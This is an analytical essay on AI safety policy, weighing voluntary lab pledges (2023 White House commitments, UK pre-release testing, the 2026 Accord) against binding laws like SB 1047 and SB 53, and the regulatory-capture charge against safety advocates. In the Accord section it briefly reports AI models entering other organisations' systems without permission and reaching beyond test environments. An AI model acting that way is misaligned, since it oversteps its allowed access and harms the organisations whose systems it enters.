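| Harm the firms prevent voluntarily | Public's gain without a campaign | Public's gain after a successful campaign | Does the public campaign? |
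|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $70 million | Yes |
| $50 million | $50 million | $70 million | Yes |
| $75 million | $75 million | $70 million | No |

In the last row, the firms avoid a law that would have made them prevent another $25 million of harm. The public is still slightly better off than if it had fought for the law and won, so a pledge that keeps a law from passing is not necessarily a bad deal for the public. It is a bad deal if the firms promise $75 million of protection and, without anyone finding out, deliver only $40 million.

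Firms also have to do more when campaigners are stronger. If the campaigners could pass the law for only $10 million, the firms would have to prevent more than $90 million of harm to stop them. Maxwell and colleagues found support for this in data on toxic chemicals. Using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, they found that firms released less pollution as the threat grew. By this reasoning, a safety movement may improve the labs' behaviour even if it never passes a law.

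The theory also assumes that people press less for regulation when firms act voluntarily. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018) with experiments on voters, activists and government officials, all of whom press for environmental rules. The conservation group Audubon helped them study the activists. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

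The result for activists is the most uncomfortable for AI safety groups, since one might expect experienced campaigners to recognise the limits of a modest programme. The White House pledges also came close to the condition in which the effect was strongest, because the first seven signatories included most of the companies able to build a frontier model. But the experiments were about pollution, a problem people have understood and measured for decades, and they do not show how long the effect lasts in a real political fight.

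Safety groups did not publicly give up on binding law after the July 2023 pledges. Voters don't seem to have either, since most Californians polled a year later backed SB 1047. Support might have been higher without the pledges.

A pledge can also delay a law without preventing it. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, in the Review of Economic Studies, models regulation, self-regulation and boycotts together. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves the government administrative costs but leads to delays. When no regulator is active, as was roughly the case for frontier AI in the United States in 2023, pressure on firms benefits activists and harms the firms.

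In *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000), Thomas Lyon, who also worked on the model of pre-emption, considered agreements in which a government offers firms good publicity and a little technical help if they meet certain goals. He argued that these may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has already made something stronger, such as a tax, impossible. Earlier papers had treated them as a cheap way to head off clumsy regulation. If Lyon's explanation applies to AI in 2023, the pledges did not delay a law, because Congress was not about to pass one.

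### How well companies kept the White House pledges

The fullest check on the pledges came two years later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had signed by then, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They turned the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The pledge on model weights, for example, became three:

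1. Does the company have cybersecurity practices to protect the weights?
2. Does it have a programme to detect threats from insiders?
3. Does it limit access to the staff who need it?

A company earned a point on an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, gave enough evidence. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363. The whole team then settled the rest.

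The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple scored lowest with 13 per cent. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged about 45.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored nothing and the average was 17 per cent. (Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9 per cent, but the company scores they describe fit only the lower figure.) Companies did best on watermarking, averaging 92 per cent, but many got full marks because they made no audio or images to label. The eight that did make audio or images averaged 84 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of risk named in the first pledge.

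These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only the sixth pledge required them to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its weights. Scores can also be too high. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues doubted that pledges as vague as this one meant much.

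It is also unclear how much the pledges changed. Every company reported what its models could do, but such reports also serve as advertising. Wang and colleagues suspected that the July signatories scored higher because their business practices already suited the commitments. If so, those companies would anyway have done much of what earned them 69 per cent, and anyone who relaxed because of the pledges gained little.

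An earlier review suggests the same. On the first anniversary of the pledges, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all except Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the magazine found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and public reporting. The review relied on the companies' own brief answers.

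The White House had created no way to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suit each company's business and let the public verify what companies do.

### Early access for the British government

Britain wanted companies to make a more specific promise, to let government experts examine models before release. In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would give British researchers early access to new models, according to the New Statesman's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week* (2023). At the international AI summit he hosted in November, he welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". He said the new AI Safety Institute would be ready to assess the next generation of models before their release in 2024, according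 to the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

In the spring of 2024, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter relayed a Politico report that the arrangement for the institute to test models before release had largely failed. Google DeepMind had given the institute early access, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the newsletter called the most powerful public language model, without leaving the institute time to test it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called testing before deployment "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson said an American company should only have to follow American rules. Others at the labs worried that testing could leak trade secrets and slow releases.

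It is less clear that the three companies broke a promise. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where the newsletter also appeared, one reader suspected that Politico had misunderstood and that no such commitment existed. One of the newsletter's writers reviewed the evidence and thought a verbal or handshake agreement very likely, but found that nobody had published its terms. The writer thought the companies had probably violated the spirit of the agreement, but not any specific written commitment. Another commenter suggested that the companies had agreed only to a session on safety testing at the summit, and the writer accepted that in that case they had not broken any commitment.

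Accounts differ even on which companies promised pre-release access. *Safety first?*, by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and data, lists Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, but not Meta.

Politico's story supports both views of pledges. For at least six months Sunak was able to present testing as settled when it was not, the kind of reassurance critics feared. But the failure also gave advocates an argument for binding law. The Center for AI Safety wrote that companies "should not be trusted to follow through" when a commitment conflicts with their business, and that future work should aim to make such commitments legally binding, with SB 1047 as one way to do so. The labs' objections also showed what a law would have to settle, such as how much time testers get and who protects trade secrets.

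By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntary written agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models directly. Of the 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored, only these two received the point for sharing information with government.

### What the Frontier Model Forum produced

The White House pledge to join a forum for common standards led to the Frontier Model Forum, which Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum has published technical reports, partly to help its members keep their voluntary commitments. Some deal with how to put "frontier AI frameworks" into practice. These frameworks are companies' written policies for finding and managing severe risks from their models, and they were the core of the commitments companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024.

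The forum's six members had the six highest scores in Wang and colleagues' study, averaging 74 per cent against 41 for the other ten companies. Membership probably explains little of that gap, since the members include several of the richest companies in the industry. The scoring also favoured them slightly, because it gave a point for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. Seven companies earned that point, most of them through membership of this forum.

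The Forum does not appear to have taken a position on SB 1047 or SB 53. It would have struggled to agree on one, because Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while OpenAI lobbied against it. The Forum was better placed to influence law indirectly, by helping to define what a good safety framework contains before any legislature required one.

### From pledges to law

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, three months after the first pledges. It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the federal government how they were training them, how they protected the weights and what their red-team tests had found. The companies had covered these subjects in their pledges, and the order made reporting on them a legal duty. It set no pass mark for the tests, and the companies reported to officials, not the public.

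The order is evidence against the simplest version of the view that the pledges blocked binding law, because the administration that negotiated them did not treat them as a substitute for rules. It is weaker evidence that the pledges led to the order, because the White House was already drafting the order when it announced the pledges.

In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. As Wang and colleagues note, the voluntary commitments remained in place, so the companies' unenforced promises outlasted the order's reporting requirement. An act of Congress would have been much harder to undo. If the pledges and the order made a statute seem less urgent in 2023 and 2024, that hurt the advocates' cause when Trump revoked the order.

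The next binding version was California's SB 53 in September 2025. Its main requirement, to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, closely resembles the frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul, the Forum had written guidance on, and some labs had published on their own. This resemblance is the best evidence that pledges can prepare the way for law.

The companies' practices may also have limited the law's content. Anthropic had asked for a similar law in place of SB 1047. A law of this kind makes a company's policy a public obligation, but the company still largely decides what the policy should be. Legislators had adopted the terms that companies set, so the hopeful view and the worry about companies defining safety were both partly right.

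In 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, which showed the weakness of a policy that a company writes for itself. A law like SB 53 requires a company to disclose such a change but doesn't forbid it. Anthropic would have had less freedom under a law that set the conditions for a pause, much as SB 1047 would have barred the release of models with unreasonable risks.

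State legislators have since gone a little further. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes state laws that require transparency plans, reports of serious incidents and, in Illinois, safety audits. In October 2026 California also enacted laws creating a process for approving AI auditors.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

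The federal government had meanwhile gone back to pledges. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which officials would examine frontier models before release, similar to the one Sunak had announced three years earlier. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He had just told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

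The companies agreed to build four layers of control:

1. Monitoring of their models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and safeguards against models that hack into other systems.
2. An internal team to check that the monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. A committee of independent board members to oversee the work and receive the auditors' reports.

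The concern about hacking was a response to incidents that AI companies had reported. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

| | White House commitments, 2023 | White House Accord, 2026 |
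|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Seven companies at first, 16 by July 2024 | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia |
| Outside scrutiny | Red-teaming by outsiders | An independent auditor or evaluator |
| Deadlines | None | Several, set in December 2026 |
| Place of law | Companies keep the pledges until regulations cover the same issues | "Over time, it may make sense" to turn the steps into law |

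The Accord is more specific than the earlier pledges about who must check a company's work. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the White House also announced dates on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire an auditor and form the internal team by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027. Each "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance. The dates should make it easier for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its word, which Wang and colleagues found very hard with the 2023 pledges.

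The Accord is weaker in other ways. It names no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two auditors could apply quite different standards. The auditors will report to the company's own board. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, but Crowell & Moring warned that this may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Congress could remove much of that risk by setting the standards itself.

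The biggest change between 2023 and 2026 is in what the government said would come next. In 2023 the White House called the pledges a first step towards binding obligations. The 2026 text, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, says only that a law might make sense later. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves.

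### Whether the pledges caused the delay

Congress had passed no binding safety law for frontier models by the end of 2026, more than three years after the first pledges. The blocking view explains this, but so does Lyon's account, in which political opposition prevents a law and leaves a government with nothing stronger than a pledge. Lyon's account fits 2026 especially well, because the president who brokered the Accord was also resisting new rules, and it fits 2023 reasonably well, because AI bills were already stalling in Congress.

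Stricter ideas remained in the debate after the pledges. In the spring of 2024, Mitt Romney and three other senators, including a Democrat and an independent, proposed mandatory licensing for frontier developers in a framework aimed only at extreme risks. Around the same time, another group of senators introduced a bill to give the US AI Safety Institute a permanent role in developing evaluations and voluntary standards. Congress enacted neither, which suggests that a preference for voluntary measures was not the only obstacle.

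The clearest evidence that anyone used the pledges to resist a law is OpenAI's letter against SB 1047, in which Kwon appealed to them. Most California legislators were not persuaded, and the pledges were not among Newsom's main reasons for vetoing the bill. The companies had made the same promises in California as elsewhere, and its legislature still passed two frontier safety bills in two years.

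The timing of the pledges is harder to interpret. Firms made them when the threat of regulation was high, as Maxwell and colleagues' theory predicts. The 2023 pledges came two months after Altman's hearing, and the 2026 pledges came in the middle of a scandal over hacking agents. But public alarm also produces bills, so pledges and bills would tend to appear together even if neither affected the other. Comparing countries doesn't settle the question yet. The European Union chose binding law, and Wang and colleagues concluded that both approaches were too recent for much evidence on which works better.

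The Accord's effect on legislation may be easier to judge than that of the 2023 pledges. When the first seven companies signed in 2023, Congress had no leading frontier safety bill that the pledges could displace. The Accord's six signatories made their promises in 2026, while Trahan and Obernolte were negotiating the FRONTIER Act, which shares many of the Accord's principles, including independent evaluation. Supporters of the bill can argue that companies have already accepted its main duties, and opponents can argue that it is no longer needed. How often wavering members of Congress repeat each argument will be better evidence of the Accord's effect than any available for the 2023 pledges.

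## Whether the alliance strengthened the capture charge politically

Voluntary pledges may have kept safety advocates from getting a law by making one seem less urgent. The advocates' closeness to the labs may also have hurt them by letting opponents dismiss any safety bill as a scheme of the big companies. If that closeness gave the capture charge its force, critics should have started making the charge after advocates took up the labs' calls for rules, and should have pointed to the advocates in making it. The charge should also have faded once OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. If critics were reacting to the gap between the rules labs asked for and the rules they would accept, a lab that backed a binding law should have escaped the charge.

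### The charge in June 2023

Rowe reported that some critics were calling Altman's licensing plan a ploy against rivals on 16 May 2023, the day he proposed it. The Center for AI Safety published its approving account of his testimony about a week later, and the lab chiefs signed its extinction statement on 30 May. These critics' suspicion of OpenAI therefore did not depend on the advocates' praise. The movement's ties to OpenAI were years old by then, but the suspicion Rowe reported was about the company and its proposal.

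Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, brought the advocates into the capture charge in an essay on 6 June, *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen 2023). He applied Yandle's theory of Baptists and bootleggers to the supporters of AI regulation. In his account, the Baptists sincerely believed that AI might destroy humanity, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" that start-ups and open-source developers could not challenge. Andreessen thought the bootleggers usually win. For example, he said the big banks had turned the Dodd-Frank Act to their own advantage and were now much larger than before the law.

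Marc Andreessen made two accusations against the advocates, and neither required them to be close to a lab. He wrote that sincere campaigners give the companies cover "even when the Baptists are right", which would apply equally to a campaigner who had never met anyone from OpenAI. He also called some advocates bootleggers themselves, because they earned a living by spreading alarm. His list of who paid them included universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets, but not AI companies. One of his links led to a Stanford report on AI. Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, objected that the researchers already worked at Stanford and had found many benefits as well as some causes for concern.

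The extinction statement may still have provoked Andreessen, since he published his essay a week later. He accused people who build AI while warning about it of confessing guilt to make their work seem more important, a description that fits the lab chiefs who had just signed. But his examples of true believers included Hinton, who had left Google, and the letter asking for a pause in training, which the lab chiefs had not signed. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023) reports that he told a podcast he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington. In July he repeated the comparison with Prohibition on a podcast that his firm sponsored, Fortune (2023) reported.

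### Whom the critics blamed

Most of the prominent people who made the charge after Andreessen did not mention safety groups.

| Date | Speaker | Whom the speaker accused | What the speaker said about safety groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Marc Andreessen | Chief executives of AI companies | They give the companies cover, and some are paid alarmists |
| October 2023 | Andrew Ng, AI researcher | Large technology companies | Nothing in the reported remarks |
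| July 2024 | J. D. Vance, senator | Chief executives of larger technology companies | Nothing |
| July 2024 | Eric Schmitt, senator | Big tech and the Biden administration | Nothing |
| February 2025 | J. D. Vance, vice president | Any "massive incumbent" that asks for safety rules | Nothing |
| October 2025 | David Sacks, White House AI adviser | Anthropic | Nothing in the reported post |
| October 2025 | Sriram Krishnan, White House AI adviser | Safety groups | They use California to make law for the whole country |

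Andrew Ng co-founded Google Brain, an AI research team, and taught Sam Altman at Stanford, according to Business Insider. He told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were stirring up fear of human extinction because they did not want open-source rivals. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he favoured "thoughtful regulation" but thought licensing would crush innovation. Yann LeCun of Meta also accused the labs of seeking regulatory capture in autumn 2023.

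Ng's remark is the best evidence that the alliance did harm. Safety advocates had warned of extinction for years, and that spring the Center for AI Safety had written the best-known sentence on the subject, but Ng treated the idea as a tactic of large companies. Because lab chiefs had signed the statement, this was easier to believe than if only scientists such as Hinton and Bengio had signed it. However, Ng could also point to the companies' own words, since Altman had told the Senate about his fears before the statement existed.

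Republican senators took up the charge at a Commerce Committee hearing on AI and privacy on 11 July 2024. J.D. Vance, then a leading contender to be Donald Trump's running mate (Axios, *Senate Commerce tries to boost AI and privacy before August recess*, 2024), said he worried about some dangers, such as chatbots that help predators reach children. But he complained that chief executives with an advantage in AI "will come and talk about the terrible safety dangers" and urge Congress to regulate quickly. He feared that laws passed under that pressure would help those companies rather than consumers (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-732*).

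Vance's description of executives who ask Congress for rules fits Altman's testimony better than the extinction statement, which did not ask for any law. Schmitt, a Republican from Missouri, said that big tech supported sweeping regulations because only the largest companies could comply with them. Fourteen months after Altman had proposed licensing, it was still a useful example for people suspicious of the large companies. Morgan Reed, who represented an association of app developers, told Schmitt that the companies able to get a licence for large language models would "just happen to be" those worth trillions of dollars.

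Politico had reported nine months earlier that Open Philanthropy, an early backer of OpenAI, was paying for AI fellows in Congress. A senator could have used the story to link safety advocates to the labs, but neither Vance nor Schmitt raised it in his questions.

Schmitt feared strict rules, but critics who feared weak ones also complained about the companies' access to Congress and influence over it. At the same hearing, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute said that large companies wanted regulators to ignore how they trained their models, which was "very clearly in service of their interests alone". The Brennan Center's *Senate AI Hearings Highlight Increased Need for Regulation* had warned in September 2023 that Congress was deferring too much to corporate power. It described the attendees of Schumer's closed meeting that month as mostly technology chief executives.

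### After three labs opposed SB 1047

Google and Meta wrote to California officials against SB 1047 in June 2024, a few weeks before Vance complained about executives who call for regulation. OpenAI opposed the bill in August. According to Astral Codex Ten, many opponents had called the bill a Trojan horse for capture by the big AI companies. The blog's author enjoyed seeing opposition from three of those companies prove them wrong, but he did not think any opponent had admitted the mistake or stopped making the argument.

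He supported the bill and was giving his impression of the other side, but Vance's later speech fits that impression. In February 2025, as vice president, Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that leaders should be wary "when a massive incumbent comes to us asking us for safety regulations" and should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent (quoted in Kowatek's *In Paris, JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech supremacy*). By then OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed the most prominent safety bill in the country.

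Critics could partly reconcile OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 with the capture charge. OpenAI said in its letter against the state bill that it wanted federal rules, so they could still suspect it of hoping for a federal licence that would protect it.

The persistence of the charge also makes it doubtful that advocates could have ended it by breaking with the labs. In 2024 they publicly broke with OpenAI, Google and Meta over the bill they cared about most, and the people who made the charge gave them little credit for it. The break may have come too late to change the impression formed in 2023. That cannot be ruled out, because nobody can observe how the same critics would have treated a movement that had kept its distance from the start.

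Critics on the left may have been more willing to reconsider. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that socialists used to accuse people like him of being "tech company stooges", which he had taken for a routine insult. After Jacobin, a socialist magazine, described the dispute over SB 1047 as one between trillion-dollar companies and civil society groups, he thought the accusation might have been sincere and that advocates had helped to answer it by standing up to large companies. If so, advocates had lost some allies by being close to the labs and won a few back in the fight over SB 1047.

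His evidence is thin, though. Nathan Robinson, the editor of Current Affairs, another socialist magazine, had also become more worried about AI, but he gave a different reason. He had used the systems and found them far more powerful than he expected.

Ordinary voters do not seem to have accepted the capture charge. More than a year after Andreessen's essay, the California poll whose wording both sides had agreed on showed a clear majority for SB 1047, with strong support among Republicans as well as Democrats. The poll did not measure how a company's endorsement affected that support. To measure that effect, a pollster would have to describe the same bill to two random groups and tell only one of them that a lab supported it. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues tested instead whether voluntary action by companies reduces people's support for a law.

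### Anthropic's support for a binding law

Anthropic was the only major lab to back California's SB 53, and it opposed the attempt in Congress to block state AI laws for a decade, according to Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. On 14 October 2025, two weeks after SB 53 became law, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's chief adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as reported by Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. His attack on a lab that had supported regulation suggests that critics did not mainly object to labs praising regulation and then fighting it.

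Sacks's post responded to and quoted an essay in which Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company and the administration agreed in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

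Support for a binding law could not protect Anthropic from Sacks, because his capture charge was that it wanted regulation to keep competitors out. To an advocate, a lab that accepts legal duties shows that it meant what it said, but Sacks could treat the same support as proof that the lab wanted rules its smaller rivals could not afford. SB 53 is a poor example of such a rule, since it does not require smaller companies to publish a safety plan. However, Sacks was complaining about state regulation in general, and other bills might burden start-ups more.

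Anthropic had given the White House other reasons to dislike it. Amodei had likened Trump to a "feudal warlord" and criticised the administration for letting too many advanced chips go to China. Sacks said Anthropic had deliberately presented itself as a foe of the administration. He denied targeting the company, and pointed out that the White House had recently approved its Claude app for government use.

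Two billionaires who joined the argument had switched sides since 2024. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist whose firm had invested in Anthropic, had been one of the influential opponents of SB 1047, according to Astral Codex Ten. He now defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", and Sacks replied by calling him the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump". Elon Musk, who had endorsed SB 1047, sided with Sacks. Each man's side in this quarrel matched his attitude to Trump and his business interests (Musk owned a rival lab) rather than his position on SB 1047.

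Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, made the strongest attack on the safety groups themselves. He complained of an "AI safety industrial complex" whose members, he thought, were using their influence in California to write AI law for everyone else. By Nolan's account, he also argued that the effective altruism and AI safety lobby had traditionally sided with the left and was angry at having lost influence. Andreessen said the companies had used the advocates as cover, whereas Krishnan presented them as people with power of their own. His complaint would have been much the same if they had never worked with a lab.

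### Biden and the opposition to SB 1047

Shortly after Trump's election, Anton Leicht, a doctoral researcher who also works for an AI policy think tank, argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that safety advocates had pushed for binding rules too early. They had to describe dangers that did not exist yet, and lost credibility when evidence suggested that current models posed only limited biological risks. Such rules also bring paperwork and reporting duties immediately, while their benefits come later or go unnoticed. Leicht thought advocates should have put more effort into institutions such as the AI Safety Institutes, which faced much less resistance.

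Leicht also blamed political alliances. In Europe, advocates wanted rules on general-purpose models in the AI Act, and had to defend the whole act alongside civil society groups that many conservatives disliked. In California, SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, supported SB 1047, which let opponents say that the bill's supporters simply wanted to slow AI down. In the article's only sentence on capture, Leicht wrote that opponents had described extensive evaluation requirements as regulatory capture when the requirements matched the leading developers' own safety agendas, and that this had drawn much criticism from civil society.

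Advocates and labs both wanted tests for dangerous capabilities, partly because they had the same fears. Even a group that had refused every meeting with OpenAI would have looked like its ally if it asked for the same tests. Advocates could have avoided the resemblance only by demanding things the labs opposed, as they later did with SB 1047, and some of the bill's opponents called that capture too.

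The advocates' association with President Biden probably explains more of the Republican hostility than their association with the labs does. Biden's White House negotiated the 2023 pledges and issued the executive order, and Schmitt described an "unholy alliance" between that administration and big tech. Leicht faulted advocates for failing to protect the order from partisan politics. Trump revoked it on returning to office in January 2025, three weeks before Vance's speech in Paris. The two explanations overlap, however, because the pledges were a joint project of the labs and the administration. By praising them, advocates associated themselves more closely with both.

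Vance also distrusted large technology companies for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. In Paris he warned against letting AI fall under the control of "massive players" who would use it to censor people (Vance 2025, *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*). He complained that governments, businesses and non-profits had pushed social agendas through AI, citing an image generator that had depicted George Washington as Black. With those views, he would probably have been suspicious of any large company that asked for rules.

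The capture charge predates SB 1047, which Wiener introduced eight months after Andreessen's essay, but the bill brought together the people who made the charge. Leicht wrote that the bill's critics, from open-source academics to start-ups, had mostly kept opposing it despite large concessions. He expected them to be more effective next time because they knew one another and which arguments to use. He was partly right. California passed SB 53 within a year, but it was a much lighter law, and by then investors and technology executives had set up Leading the Future to fight strict AI rules across the country.

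Andreessen's firm still uses the theme. a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* cites his essay, describes advocacy groups as a mixture of idealists who think they are protecting the public and opportunists who know they are protecting market share, and gives this as the reason the firm built its own political programme. But a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups has a commercial reason to oppose costly rules, and would have had one even if advocates had spent 2023 attacking OpenAI.

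### How much the alliance can explain

The alliance did almost nothing to start the capture charge. Altman prompted it by calling for licensing, and critics responded the same day. But the alliance probably helped the charge spread. The lab chiefs' signatures let Ng present a long-standing fear as a corporate tactic, and the advocates' friendliness to the labs may have put off some people on the left who would otherwise have listened. Leicht's remark about civil society critics is consistent with this, though the overlap he described was in policy.

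The capture charge explains only some of the advocates' defeats. Newsom did not mention capture when he vetoed SB 1047, and his complaint that the bill left out smaller models is nearly the opposite of the fear that it would crush them. Trump's election alone was enough to end Biden's executive order. In July 2025, five months after Vance's speech in Paris, the Senate voted almost unanimously to remove the moratorium on state AI laws. Senators who believed that state safety rules mainly served the largest companies would have had good reason to keep the moratorium.

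If safety groups had kept their distance from the labs in 2023, Andreessen could have published nearly the same essay, and Vance and Sacks would have had the same executives to quote. Ng's version of the charge would have been harder to defend. The advocates might have found it easier to work with civil-rights groups and the left, but Republicans might then have distrusted them even more. These judgements rest on public statements, and a governor or senator may have privately dismissed a safety group because of its ties to the labs.
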